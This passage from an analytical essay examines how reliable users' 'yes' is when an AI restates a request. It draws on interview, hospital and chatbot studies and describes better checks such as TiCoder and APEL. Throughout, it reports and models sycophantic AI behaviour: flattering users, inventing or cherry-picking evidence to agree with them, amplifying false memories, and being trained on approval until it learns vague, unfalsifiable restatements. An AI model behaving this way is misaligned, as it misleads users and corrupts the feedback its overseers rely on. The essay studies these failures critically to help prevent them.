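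Both sides could accept that the yeses were unreliable, but the right response depends on the cause. If the cause is a fixed trait, an interviewer can do little except give the person's answers less weight. If the interview itself is the cause, the interviewer can ask simpler questions and avoid repeating them after a clear answer. Discounting what disabled people say can also mean ignoring what they really want, which is another reason to improve the questions. An AI agent that treated a disabled user's approval as meaningless would make the same mistake.

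The dispute also shows how hard it is to tell whether people agree out of deference or because they can't understand the question. Someone who says yes to a question they can't follow may seem to be trying to please. People without disabilities may also say yes when a survey asks about something unfamiliar.

### Does stress itself make people agree?

People in emergency departments and police cells are often under stress, but stress may not be the reason their claims are unreliable. Engel told The New York Times (2008) that emergency departments, with their hurried doctors and anxious patients, aren't the best place to absorb information. That is a claim about attention and memory, and it doesn't imply that anxious patients are more willing to say yes.

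The caution study allows a rough comparison between suspects in custody and people at a job centre, whom Fenner and colleagues chose to match the suspects in intellectual ability. Understanding was very limited in both groups, so custody doesn't seem to explain why the suspects did badly. People outside custody also claimed full understanding they didn't have. Only two people in the whole study didn't claim full understanding, so at least 22 of the 24 people at the job centre claimed it.

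This doesn't prove that stress has no effect on agreement. When almost everybody in the calmer group already says yes, stress can't raise the rate much. Fenner and colleagues also compared two settings rather than making some people more stressed than others, and some of the job seekers may have been quite anxious too.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by showing people both right and wrong restatements. Suppose calm users confirm 95% of right readings and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows how stress might change these rates. The first row uses the noisy-choice model and lowers β, the reliability of people's choices, from 3 to 1. The second assumes that a fifth of stressed users say yes automatically and the rest answer as before.

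| Possible effect of stress | Right readings confirmed | Wrong readings confirmed | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users check less reliably | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Some users agree automatically | 96% | 24% | 4.0 |

Users who can't concentrate and users who agree automatically accept wrong readings at almost the same rate, so an experiment that counted only missed errors couldn't distinguish between them. But users who can't concentrate reject far more correct readings, so an agent would hear many mistaken objections from them, while users who agree automatically would rarely object.

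The hospital studies mainly document failures of understanding and recall, so they point more towards attention and memory. *Do Patients Understand Their Discharge Instructions?* (Syrek and Kolacki, 2025) summarises a review covering 5,314 emergency patients. On average, patients correctly recalled 47% of spoken instructions, 58% of written ones and 67% of those on video. The underlying studies varied widely, and emotional state is only one of several factors that may have affected recall. Still, how hospitals present information may matter a good deal even in a stressful setting.

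An AI's user should have less of this difficulty, because a written restatement stays on the screen. A stressed user can reread it, while a suspect can't reread a caution that an officer recites too quickly. But the user still has to remember everything the task requires. Someone arranging a funeral or cancelling a stolen card may forget a constraint they would normally remember, and then see nothing wrong with a restatement that omits it.

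### Are people polite to computers?

Deference to doctors and police officers matters more for AI if people also defer to machines. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people treat computers socially. People usually rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when somebody else does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) tested whether the same is true of computers. Thirty people worked with a computer and then rated its performance using the same computer, an identical one or paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than the others. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that used voices, had the same result.

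The "computers are social actors" theory holds that people automatically follow social rules with machines. Its originators expected it to apply to everyone, including experienced users. But these experiments had only about ten people in each group, and small samples can easily exaggerate an effect.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and praised its own teaching when it marked the answers, so that the polite response was obvious. In the original experiment, ratings of the computer averaged 5.6 when participants gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one, but in the new experiment both averages were 5.7. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect close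 to the original size, but not a small one.

Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. This fits poorly with an earlier experiment in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, in which 25 people who had never used a handheld computer tried one and expressed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Heyselaar also says the replication may be flawed because people today may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been equally polite on both machines.

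*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots might still bring back the effect because they converse far more fluently than those desktop programs, and adds that chatbots are still an emerging technology. By contrast, *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a view that people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,684 people that supports parts of both positions. People were polite to AI, but their politeness faded faster over a session than it did between humans. It faded more slowly when the AI had a human-like avatar.

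Direct comparisons suggest that people defer less to a machine than to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to engage, appease or defer to an interviewer when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. People may also feel less embarrassed with a machine. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive subjects with an AI interviewer as with a human one. But people who feel comfortable may still not be candid. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) warns that conversational agents may lead people to disclose more but also to shade their answers towards what is socially acceptable.

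Politeness probably distorts ratings more than it distorts confirmations. Rating a computer tutor generously has no consequences for the user, whereas someone who politely accepts the wrong flight ends up with the wrong booking. Callers to RoomLine almost never said yes to a wrong value, and users of Claude Code push back after nearly half of their prompts. A user may still defer to an AI because it seems to know more, rather than out of politeness. The politeness experiments don't test this kind of deference, which could grow as AI systems become more capable.

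### Distressed, second-language and inexperienced users

Neither the caution studies nor the politeness experiments measured how often distressed people, people using a second language or newcomers to chatbots confirm an AI's wrong interpretation, and the indirect evidence is thin. Sheikh's sample included 27 patients whose first language was neither English nor French, and they understood their instructions about as well as the others. But the study excluded people who couldn't speak English or French well enough to take part, and 27 people are too few to reveal a moderate difference. *Feedback by Design* found that several inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback, which is a different obstacle from deference and easier to remove.

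An experiment could give each group restatements known to be right or wrong, record how often people confirmed each kind, and then ask those who had accepted an error whether they had noticed it. People who had noticed would have been reluctant to object, while the others would need a restatement that was easier to check.

Until someone measures stressed and deferential users separately, an average likelihood ratio may be badly wrong for the users who most need protection. If one user in ten says yes to everything, and the rest confirm 95% of right readings and 5% of wrong ones, the average ratio would raise an agent's confidence in its reading from 80% to 96% after a yes. Its confidence should stay at 80% when the user is someone who always agrees, because that user would have said yes either way.

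A user's history can help identify people who always say yes. In this example, if the agent reads 80% of requests correctly, an ordinary user has only about a 0.5% chance of approving 20 restatements in a row, so someone who does is about 95% likely to be a user who always says yes. If the agent is right 95% of the time, that probability falls to about 45%, because even a careful user would have few reasons to object. As the agent improves, it therefore takes longer to recognise users who always say yes.

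## What happens when an AI learns from users' agreement?

An AI system can learn from a user's yes in two ways. Within a conversation, it can treat the interpretation the user accepted as settled and build its later messages on it. During training, developers can collect approvals from many users and adjust the system to win more of them. Either process can become a feedback loop. When a user mistakenly says yes in a conversation, the mistake shapes what they see next, which makes another mistaken yes more likely. Repeated training on approvals makes the system better at winning approval, but not necessarily at understanding users.

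### Building on an early reading

Suppose that after the user in the file example accepts the rule, the agent stores it as "the user's definition of old files". A week later it proposes using the same rule to clean up a shared drive, and then proposes repeating the clean-up every month. The user can check each proposal, but will probably compare it with the rule they already approved, which it matches. Neither the user nor the agent mentions the superseded drafts the user originally meant.

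Language models tend to stick with their early interpretations of a request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. A maths problem might begin by asking how long a task will take and give the necessary numbers later. The 15 models they tested scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Rewording wasn't the main cause, because models that received all the pieces in one message scored about 95% as well as with the original text.

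The models kept most of the ability they needed, with scores in good runs falling by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer even after the user provided information that contradicted it. Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem in both models they tested this way.

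*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports a method that substantially reduces it. This explanation fits the finding that good runs stayed fairly good. On either account, a wrong early reading causes the loss.

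The models in Laban and Hayashi's study stuck to their guesses even though the simulated users never confirmed them. Mistaken confirmation could well make this worse. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of how to repair failed conversations, cites research in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but often succeeded when told where the error was. A user who confirms a wrong reading steers the model away from the error. The added harm from confirmation is an inference, since none of these studies compared misreadings that users confirmed with ones they let pass.

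Asking the user questions can also help an AI correct an early misreading, though in one set of tests it usually worked better for details than for goals. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into requests and compared agents that could ask the user questions with agents that couldn't. On tasks involving files and databases, asking raised the success rates of seven models by between 12 and 24 percentage points when a detail was missing or unclear. When the fault concerned the user's goal, six of the seven gained less than 11 points. On tasks that relied on outside services, asking made results worse, partly because agents gave up too soon or stopped formatting their commands correctly.

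### When the user's own view shifts

The conversation loop is harder to escape if the user's memory or beliefs change along with the AI's interpretation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had come on foot.

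Some participants answered questions in a survey, and others answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group answered a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. A control group skipped this stage. The table shows how often participants later gave false answers about the five misleading details.

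| How participants were questioned | False memories straight afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference of about 10 points between them is the best estimate of what agreement and elaboration added. Most of that difference remained a week later. The gap between the agreeable chatbot and the control group shrank from 26 points to 16, but only because the control group was making more mistakes by then.

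People in this study answered a question about a camera and ended up with a false memory of a car. An AI's restatement can work the same way when it contains an assumption the user doesn't examine. But a stranger's robbery is harder to remember than one's own request, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree. The experiment therefore shows that agreement can distort memory, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants have this effect.

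Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled what happens to beliefs over a long conversation. They were trying to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to a chatbot for weeks. Many commentators blame sycophancy, an AI's tendency to say what pleases or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true, and each round works like this:

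1. The user voices one of the claims, choosing each in proportion to how strongly they believe it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
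4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The user treats each report as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so twelve more reports for the false claim than against it are enough to make the user 99% sure of it. Almost no simulated users became that sure within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial one.

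Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. In the model, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, so an impartial chatbot reports evidence for that claim 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true evidence can choose between two pieces, and at least one supports the false claim 64% of the time. If a user keeps voicing the false claim, most of the evidence they hear will therefore support it, even though all of it is true.

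Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. These users did much better, but sycophancy still misled some of them. A chatbot that could invent evidence stayed credible enough to mislead them when it was honest about half the time. Once it was sycophantic in 60% of rounds or more, the risk fell because users noticed the pattern and stopped relying on it.

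The simulated users reason perfectly, so they should be harder to fool than real people, but having no friends, books or search engines to consult makes them easier to fool. The simulations therefore show that agreement can cause a spiral even when users reason perfectly, but they can't show how often that happens.

In this model, the chatbot agrees with the user, while in a confirmation the user agrees with the AI. Real conversations often include both. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) classified 36.3% of the chatbots' messages in its chat logs as reflective summaries, which restate what the user has said. The chatbots often rephrased a user's idea, extended it and called it uniquely important. If the user accepts such a summary, the extension seems to be part of what the user said, and the next summary can build on it. The danger comes from what the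 chatbot adds, since summarizing isn't sycophantic in itself and careful listeners also do it.

### An invented example of learning to get a yes

If developers reward an AI when users say yes, training will favour whatever wording gets more yeses, whether or not the AI intends to seek agreement.

Suppose an AI interprets 70% of requests correctly and restates each one for the user to confirm. The restatement can be specific, with details the user can check, or vague, such as "You'd like this folder tidied up sensibly". Users confirm 95% of correct interpretations in either style, but they also confirm 30% of wrong ones when the restatement is specific and 90% when it is vague. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests in each style.

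| | Specific restatement | Vague restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Yeses to right readings | 665 | 665 |
| Yeses to wrong readings | 90 | 270 |
| Approval rate | 75.5% | 93.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 3.2 | 1.06 |
| Chance the reading is right after a yes | 88% | 71% |
| Chance the reading is right after a no | 14% | 54% |

Training on approval would favour the vague style because it gets 180 more yeses, although all of them confirm wrong readings. A yes to a vague restatement raises the AI's confidence only from 70% to 71%. The vague style also makes a no much less informative, though a no is usually the more informative answer. When a user rejects a specific restatement, the AI can be fairly sure it has misunderstood, but when a user rejects a vague one, the AI is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

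The AI could get the same approval rate by understanding people better, but that would be far harder. With specific restatements, it would have to interpret almost 98% of requests correctly to reach 93.5% approval. Once it has switched to vague restatements, it also gains little approval by improving its understanding. Raising accuracy from 70% to 100% would increase approval by 19.5 points with specific restatements but by only 1.5 points with vague ones.

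Developers could penalise misreadings that are discovered later. If a yes is worth one point, the specific style scores higher only when the expected penalty for a misreading the user confirmed is more than one point. If one in four of these misreadings is discovered, the penalty for each discovered one must be more than four points. Most may never be discovered, because chatbot users seldom mention failures.

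Real users might soon tire of empty restatements, and developers usually reward things besides approval. No study described here follows a system that became vaguer because its developers trained it on confirmations. Bohus and Rudnicky trained models on callers' yes and no answers, but only to estimate when the telephone system had misheard. The wording of its questions stayed the same, so the system couldn't learn to ask easier ones. The evidence for the training loop comes mainly from a related signal, users' ratings of whole answers and conversations.

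### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

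Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision. It had judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had used in training. If training had made the model better at winning approval without making it more helpful, that fault would have raised the ratings and looked like an improvement. In the invented example, a developer who compared the two styles by approval rate would likewise choose the vague one.

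OpenAI's account is the clearest public description of the training loop in a widely used product, but it can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company described its explanation as an early assessment. It still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This fits the general pattern that objections are more informative than approval. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem after the release, so the company could keep listening to users as long as it stopped treating their approval as proof that the model was better.

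### Do people rate agreement too highly?

The idea that human feedback can make models sycophantic was already familiar in 2023, when Sharma and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. More recent research has measured how people rate sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the online forum posts where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

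The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where forum members had sided against them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. Where the researchers asked about AI advice, participants also trusted the supportive AI more and were more willing to use it again. But it left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, participants' ratings of being in the right were 25% higher with the supportive chatbot than with the critical one, and their willingness to make amends was 10% lower.

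The critical chatbot was an extreme comparison. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral version, so people may have disliked being condemned without especially valuing flattery. In the live conversations, some people may also have been right about their conflict, in which case the supportive chatbot gave the better answer. The imagined dilemmas provide stronger evidence on this point, because participants gave higher ratings to the answer that most outsiders thought was wrong.

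In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at ratings outside the laboratory. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with Claude that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations.

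They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. They were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own.

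The difference may arise partly because people who have adopted a false belief don't know it, whereas someone who sent a message the AI wrote may regret it as soon as the reply arrives. If so, ratings work best for harms that users can recognise, just as confirmations work best for errors they can see. Part of the difference also comes from the method. The classifiers often detected the second kind of harm from the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Users also chose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question.

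Unlike the random errors in Wu's experiment with reversed labels, these errors consistently lean towards answers that please people, so collecting more ratings won't correct them.

### What may keep the training loop in check

The same study suggests that learning from approval may not always make models worse. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to lead it to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that a standard preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest did not much change how often this behaviour occurred. The preference model had learned to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset the effect of users' approval. However, it still didn't discourage the behaviour, and the prompts were artificial.

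Developers now often combine human feedback with examples generated from written principles about how a model should behave, although Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central. OpenAI reported that its main reward signal had held sycophancy back until the update weakened that signal, which suggests that the balance between training signals matters. After withdrawing the update, the company said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and could block a release over such problems.

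Recent models seem better at some of the skills that would weaken both loops. In Potts and Sudhof's comparison, a newer model skipped needed clarifying questions much less often than the older ChatGPT models did. The figures for sycophancy are older. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, so their results don't describe the models people use in late 2026. The trend in Anthropic's ratings is also inconclusive. The share of rated conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, judgements or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, while signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from the models and how much from changes in who used them, what they discussed or who chose to leave a rating.

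Better models may also make mistaken approval harder to spot. Crude flattery annoyed many people, but they see nothing to complain about in a plausible restatement that is slightly too general. A test for compliments or false agreement would not detect this error.

### Do simulated users say yes too easily?

Developers increasingly test and train assistants on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a customer or colleague. Simulated users are cheaper than people and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. But if they agree more readily than people do, an assistant could learn to ask questions that get agreement only from them.

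Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. Both played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, varied less, and gave more information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to adapt without objecting. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale.

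Simulators differed widely in how closely their reactions to errors resembled people's. GPT-5.1 scored 88 out of 100 and Qwen3-235B scored 56, while different groups of people scored about 94 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that changing only the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points.

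Simulated users are sometimes harder to please than real ones. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study of shopping assistants, real customers reported more satisfaction and trust than simulated ones. However, AI judges that assessed the conversations from outside overestimated the customers' satisfaction.

None of these studies measured how often simulated users confirm a wrong restatement, and they could do so more or less often than people. Simulated users' cooperative manner should make them less likely to object, but they may be much better at noticing the mistake because they often have the correct answer in writing. Bao and colleagues gave their simulator the user's true goal along with the faulty request, so that it could guide the agent back to that goal. The simulator was in much the same position as the Ann Arbor voters who had a list to compare with their printed ballots.

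This may explain one of Bao and colleagues' results. They gave their simulated users five personalities, one of which lacked confidence and relied on the agent's suggestions. Agents succeeded on 65% of tasks with these deferential users, compared with 67% for logical, precise users and 57% for evasive ones, the lowest rate. A real person who defers to an agent might accept its wrong suggestion, but the simulated one still knew the right answer. Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were following written instructions, so they too may have caught errors that they would miss in a request of their own.

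A direct test would show the same right and wrong restatements to simulated users and to people with requests of their own, then compare how often each group confirms each kind. It would also need simulated users who don't have a complete written account of what they want. An agent that learns from simulated users who do have one could come to trust confirmation far more than real users' answers justify.

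## Which checks reveal more than asking "is that right?"

Training on approval favours restatements that users would accept whatever they meant. In a useful check, the user's answer depends on what they meant. To write one, an agent has to think of another meaning the user could have had in mind and find a case where the two meanings lead to different results.

### One request, checked three ways

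*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. If the list is [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one 2, while another may want [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. At least two more readings are possible. A user may want to keep the last copy instead of the first, giving [1, 3, 2, 4], or to remove only adjacent repeats, which would leave this list unchanged.

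Suppose the agent plans to keep the first copy. The table shows how a careful user with each meaning would answer three different checks.

| What the user means | "I'll remove the duplicates. Is that right?" | "Should I keep one copy of a repeated number, drop it entirely, or neither?" | "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 would become 1, 2, 3, 4. Is that right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy | Yes | Keep one copy | Yes |
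| Keep the last copy | Yes | Keep one copy | No |
| Drop repeated numbers entirely | Yes | Drop it | No |
| Remove only side-by-side repeats | Yes | Neither | No |

Everyone says yes to the first check because it only repeats the user's words, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 1. The second check separates most of the meanings, and its "neither" option lets the last user object without inventing an answer. But it misses the difference between the first and last copy, which the agent never thought of.

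The third check exposes all three misunderstandings, including the one the agent hadn't considered. It also ends with "is that right?", so that phrase matters less than whether the thing the user is judging would look wrong to someone who meant something else. If the user says no, though, the agent still doesn't know which other meaning they had in mind. The agent could follow up, or show several possible results and ask which one is right.

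A badly chosen example is no better than a vague restatement. If the agent had shown that 1, 2, 3 would stay as 1, 2, 3, all four users would have said yes. In the file example, every draft the user wanted to delete was more than a year old, so the user would also have honestly said yes to a sample of those drafts. Only the signed contract could expose the misunderstanding. The agent could have found the contract by working out which files each plausible reading of "old" would delete, then showing the user the files that only some readings would delete.

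The checks in the table work only if users read the question and think about it. If users click the first option without reading it, putting the options in random order would at least stop their clicks from always favouring the agent's own interpretation.

### Judging results instead of programs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that looks for revealing examples automatically:

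1. The user describes a small program in words.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test gives an input and the output the program should produce.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half.
4. The user says whether the output in that test is right or wrong, or that the program shouldn't have to handle such an input.
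5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

TiCoder counts how many candidate programs pass and fail each test, then scores the test by dividing the smaller number by the larger. If five pass and five fail, the score is 1, and either answer from the user will remove half of them. If all ten pass, the score is 0, and the user's answer can't help choose between them.

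Fifteen programmers tried to find the one correct program among five suggestions. Each did one task without tests, one in which they judged two tests, and one in which they saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the outputs. They answered correctly 40% of the time without tests, 84% when judging tests, and 64% when supplying outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically reliable.

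Some of that gain came from having fewer programs to read, because the programmers' answers to the tests removed one or two of the wrong ones. The study shows that examples can help people pick the right program, but because the programmers were working from someone else's description, it doesn't measure how often people would confirm a misreading of their own request.

One task bears more directly on that question. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with that answer approved it, but when TiCoder hid the answer, half of the participants wrote 3. Some of the people who approved 0 might therefore have approved 3 if TiCoder had shown it. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

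In another task, both tests were wrong, and everyone who judged them noticed. One claimed that "Hello_world" consisted only of lowercase letters, an error visible at a glance. This is encouraging, but only about five people judged the two tests, making about ten judgements in all. If people really confirmed a quarter of such errors, there would still be about a 6% chance that all ten judgements were correct.

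Users who supply the expected result themselves show what they want without being influenced by the agent's answer, but they also have more chances to make a mistake. If a user supplies a wrong output, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test they aren't sure about.

### People who can't read the program

Examples may be most valuable to users who can't judge the AI's work directly. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) tested this with database queries, using a system called APEL. One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake in the code. APEL can expose it with a tiny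 database in which Alice Smith owns a cat and Alice Jones owns a dog. The faulty query returns "Alice", although neither Alice has both pets.

APEL searches for a database that is small enough to check by eye and on which the candidate queries give different results. It then asks people which result is right, always offering "none of the above" as an option. The examples it showed contained about eight records on average, compared with more than 33,000 in the sample databases supplied with the original requests.

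Eleven university students with no experience of SQL, the language of the queries, worked through 240 requests this way. They chose the right option 72% of the time. APEL allowed for their mistakes by using Bayes' rule to lower the probability of the queries they had voted against, without ruling any out. After it combined the answers of two or three students per request, its top query was correct 75% of the time, up from 59% before any answers. Queries that database experts had written for the same requests were also correct 75% of the time. The comparison may slightly favour APEL, because two of the researchers used it to decide which queries were correct, although the corresponding author of the original dataset endorsed their corrections.

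An answer that is right only 72% of the time can still be good evidence if the person chose it from several options. Suppose the options are two results and "none of the above", and mistakes fall equally on the two wrong options. People then choose an option 72% of the time when it is right and 14% of the time when a particular other option is right, a ratio of about 5. With six results and "none of the above", the ratio would be about 15. In practice, mistakes will cluster on the most tempting wrong answer, which weakens the evidence against it. Still, both ratios are far higher than the 1.6 for users who confirm 95% of right readings and 60% of wrong ones.

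### Explanations that don't separate right from wrong

Explaining a query seems to help less than showing a revealing result. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, asked 26 people to repair wrong queries written by AI models. Participants produced a correct query 55% of the time without help, 56% with step-by-step explanations in plain language, 60% with a diagram of the query, and 53% with a chatbot they could tell what to change. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

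These figures measure repair, which is harder than noticing an error. They also can't be used to calculate a false-confirmation rate, because Ning and colleagues left out the cases where people moved on without changing the query (less than 10% of the data), and some of those people may have thought the query was right. When participants ignored their tool, the researchers counted the task as done without help, so the comparison between tools isn't strictly randomized.

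An explanation can't reveal that a query is wrong if the correct query would get the same explanation. *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) describes CycleSQL, a system that explains a query's result in words and uses the explanation to check the query. In one case, CycleSQL misread how the query linked two tables, wrote the same explanation for the correct and incorrect queries, and accepted the incorrect one. A person couldn't have told the two queries apart from that explanation either. Participants in a small user study said CycleSQL's explanations could help them find errors, but that doesn't show how many they would find.

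Experts can miss this kind of gap too. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated method found the flaw by altering correct results and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

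An agent could test its own restatements in the same way before showing them to a user. It could imagine several wrong outcomes and check whether the restatement rules out each one. "I'll tidy the folder sensibly" would rule out almost nothing. This test can show that a restatement is too vague, but not that it is right, because only the user can judge that, as Lahiri points out.

### What teach-back adds, and what it doesn't

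In medicine, the best-known alternative to asking "do you understand?" is teach-back, where patients explain back what they heard. Griffey, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction*, tested it in a randomised trial with emergency patients who had limited health literacy. Patients who did a teach-back better understood their medication, how to care for themselves and what follow-up they needed, but they didn't rate their own understanding any higher than the other patients did. Asking patients whether they understood would therefore have shown no benefit from teach-back.

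A larger study, published in 2020, tested teach-back in an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. Of 239 patients who had the usual talk with a doctor before going home, 49% had an incomplete understanding of at least one subject, such as their treatment or the symptoms that should bring them back. Among 244 later patients who also did a teach-back with a nurse, the figure was 11.9%. When researchers telephoned two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%, so the difference between the groups had shrunk by about half.

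The Delft researchers studied one group after the other instead of assigning patients at random, and the people scoring the answers knew which group each patient was in. The nurses also covered the same four subjects that the researchers asked about a few minutes later, so the teach-back was partly practice for the test. If a patient couldn't explain something, the nurse explained it again, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from checking and how much from hearing the information twice.

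The wider literature has similar limits. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, reports that 95% of studies found the method effective, but most measured patients' learning immediately afterwards.

When an AI restates a request, the roles are reversed, because the user judges the AI's explanation. In Delft, trained nurses judged the explanations and had instructions to cover four specific subjects. A user usually has no such list and wants to get on with the task. The improvements in these studies don't show how well users would catch an AI's mistakes.

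An agent could restore the original roles by asking the user to explain the plan. Before deleting anything, it might ask, "Which files do you expect to find in the folder afterwards?" The user in the file example might have mentioned the contract, which the agent's plan would have removed. This is the same idea as hiding the output in TiCoder. Answering takes more effort than saying yes, and a user who had forgotten about the contract still wouldn't mention it.

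### Showing the AI's picture in another form

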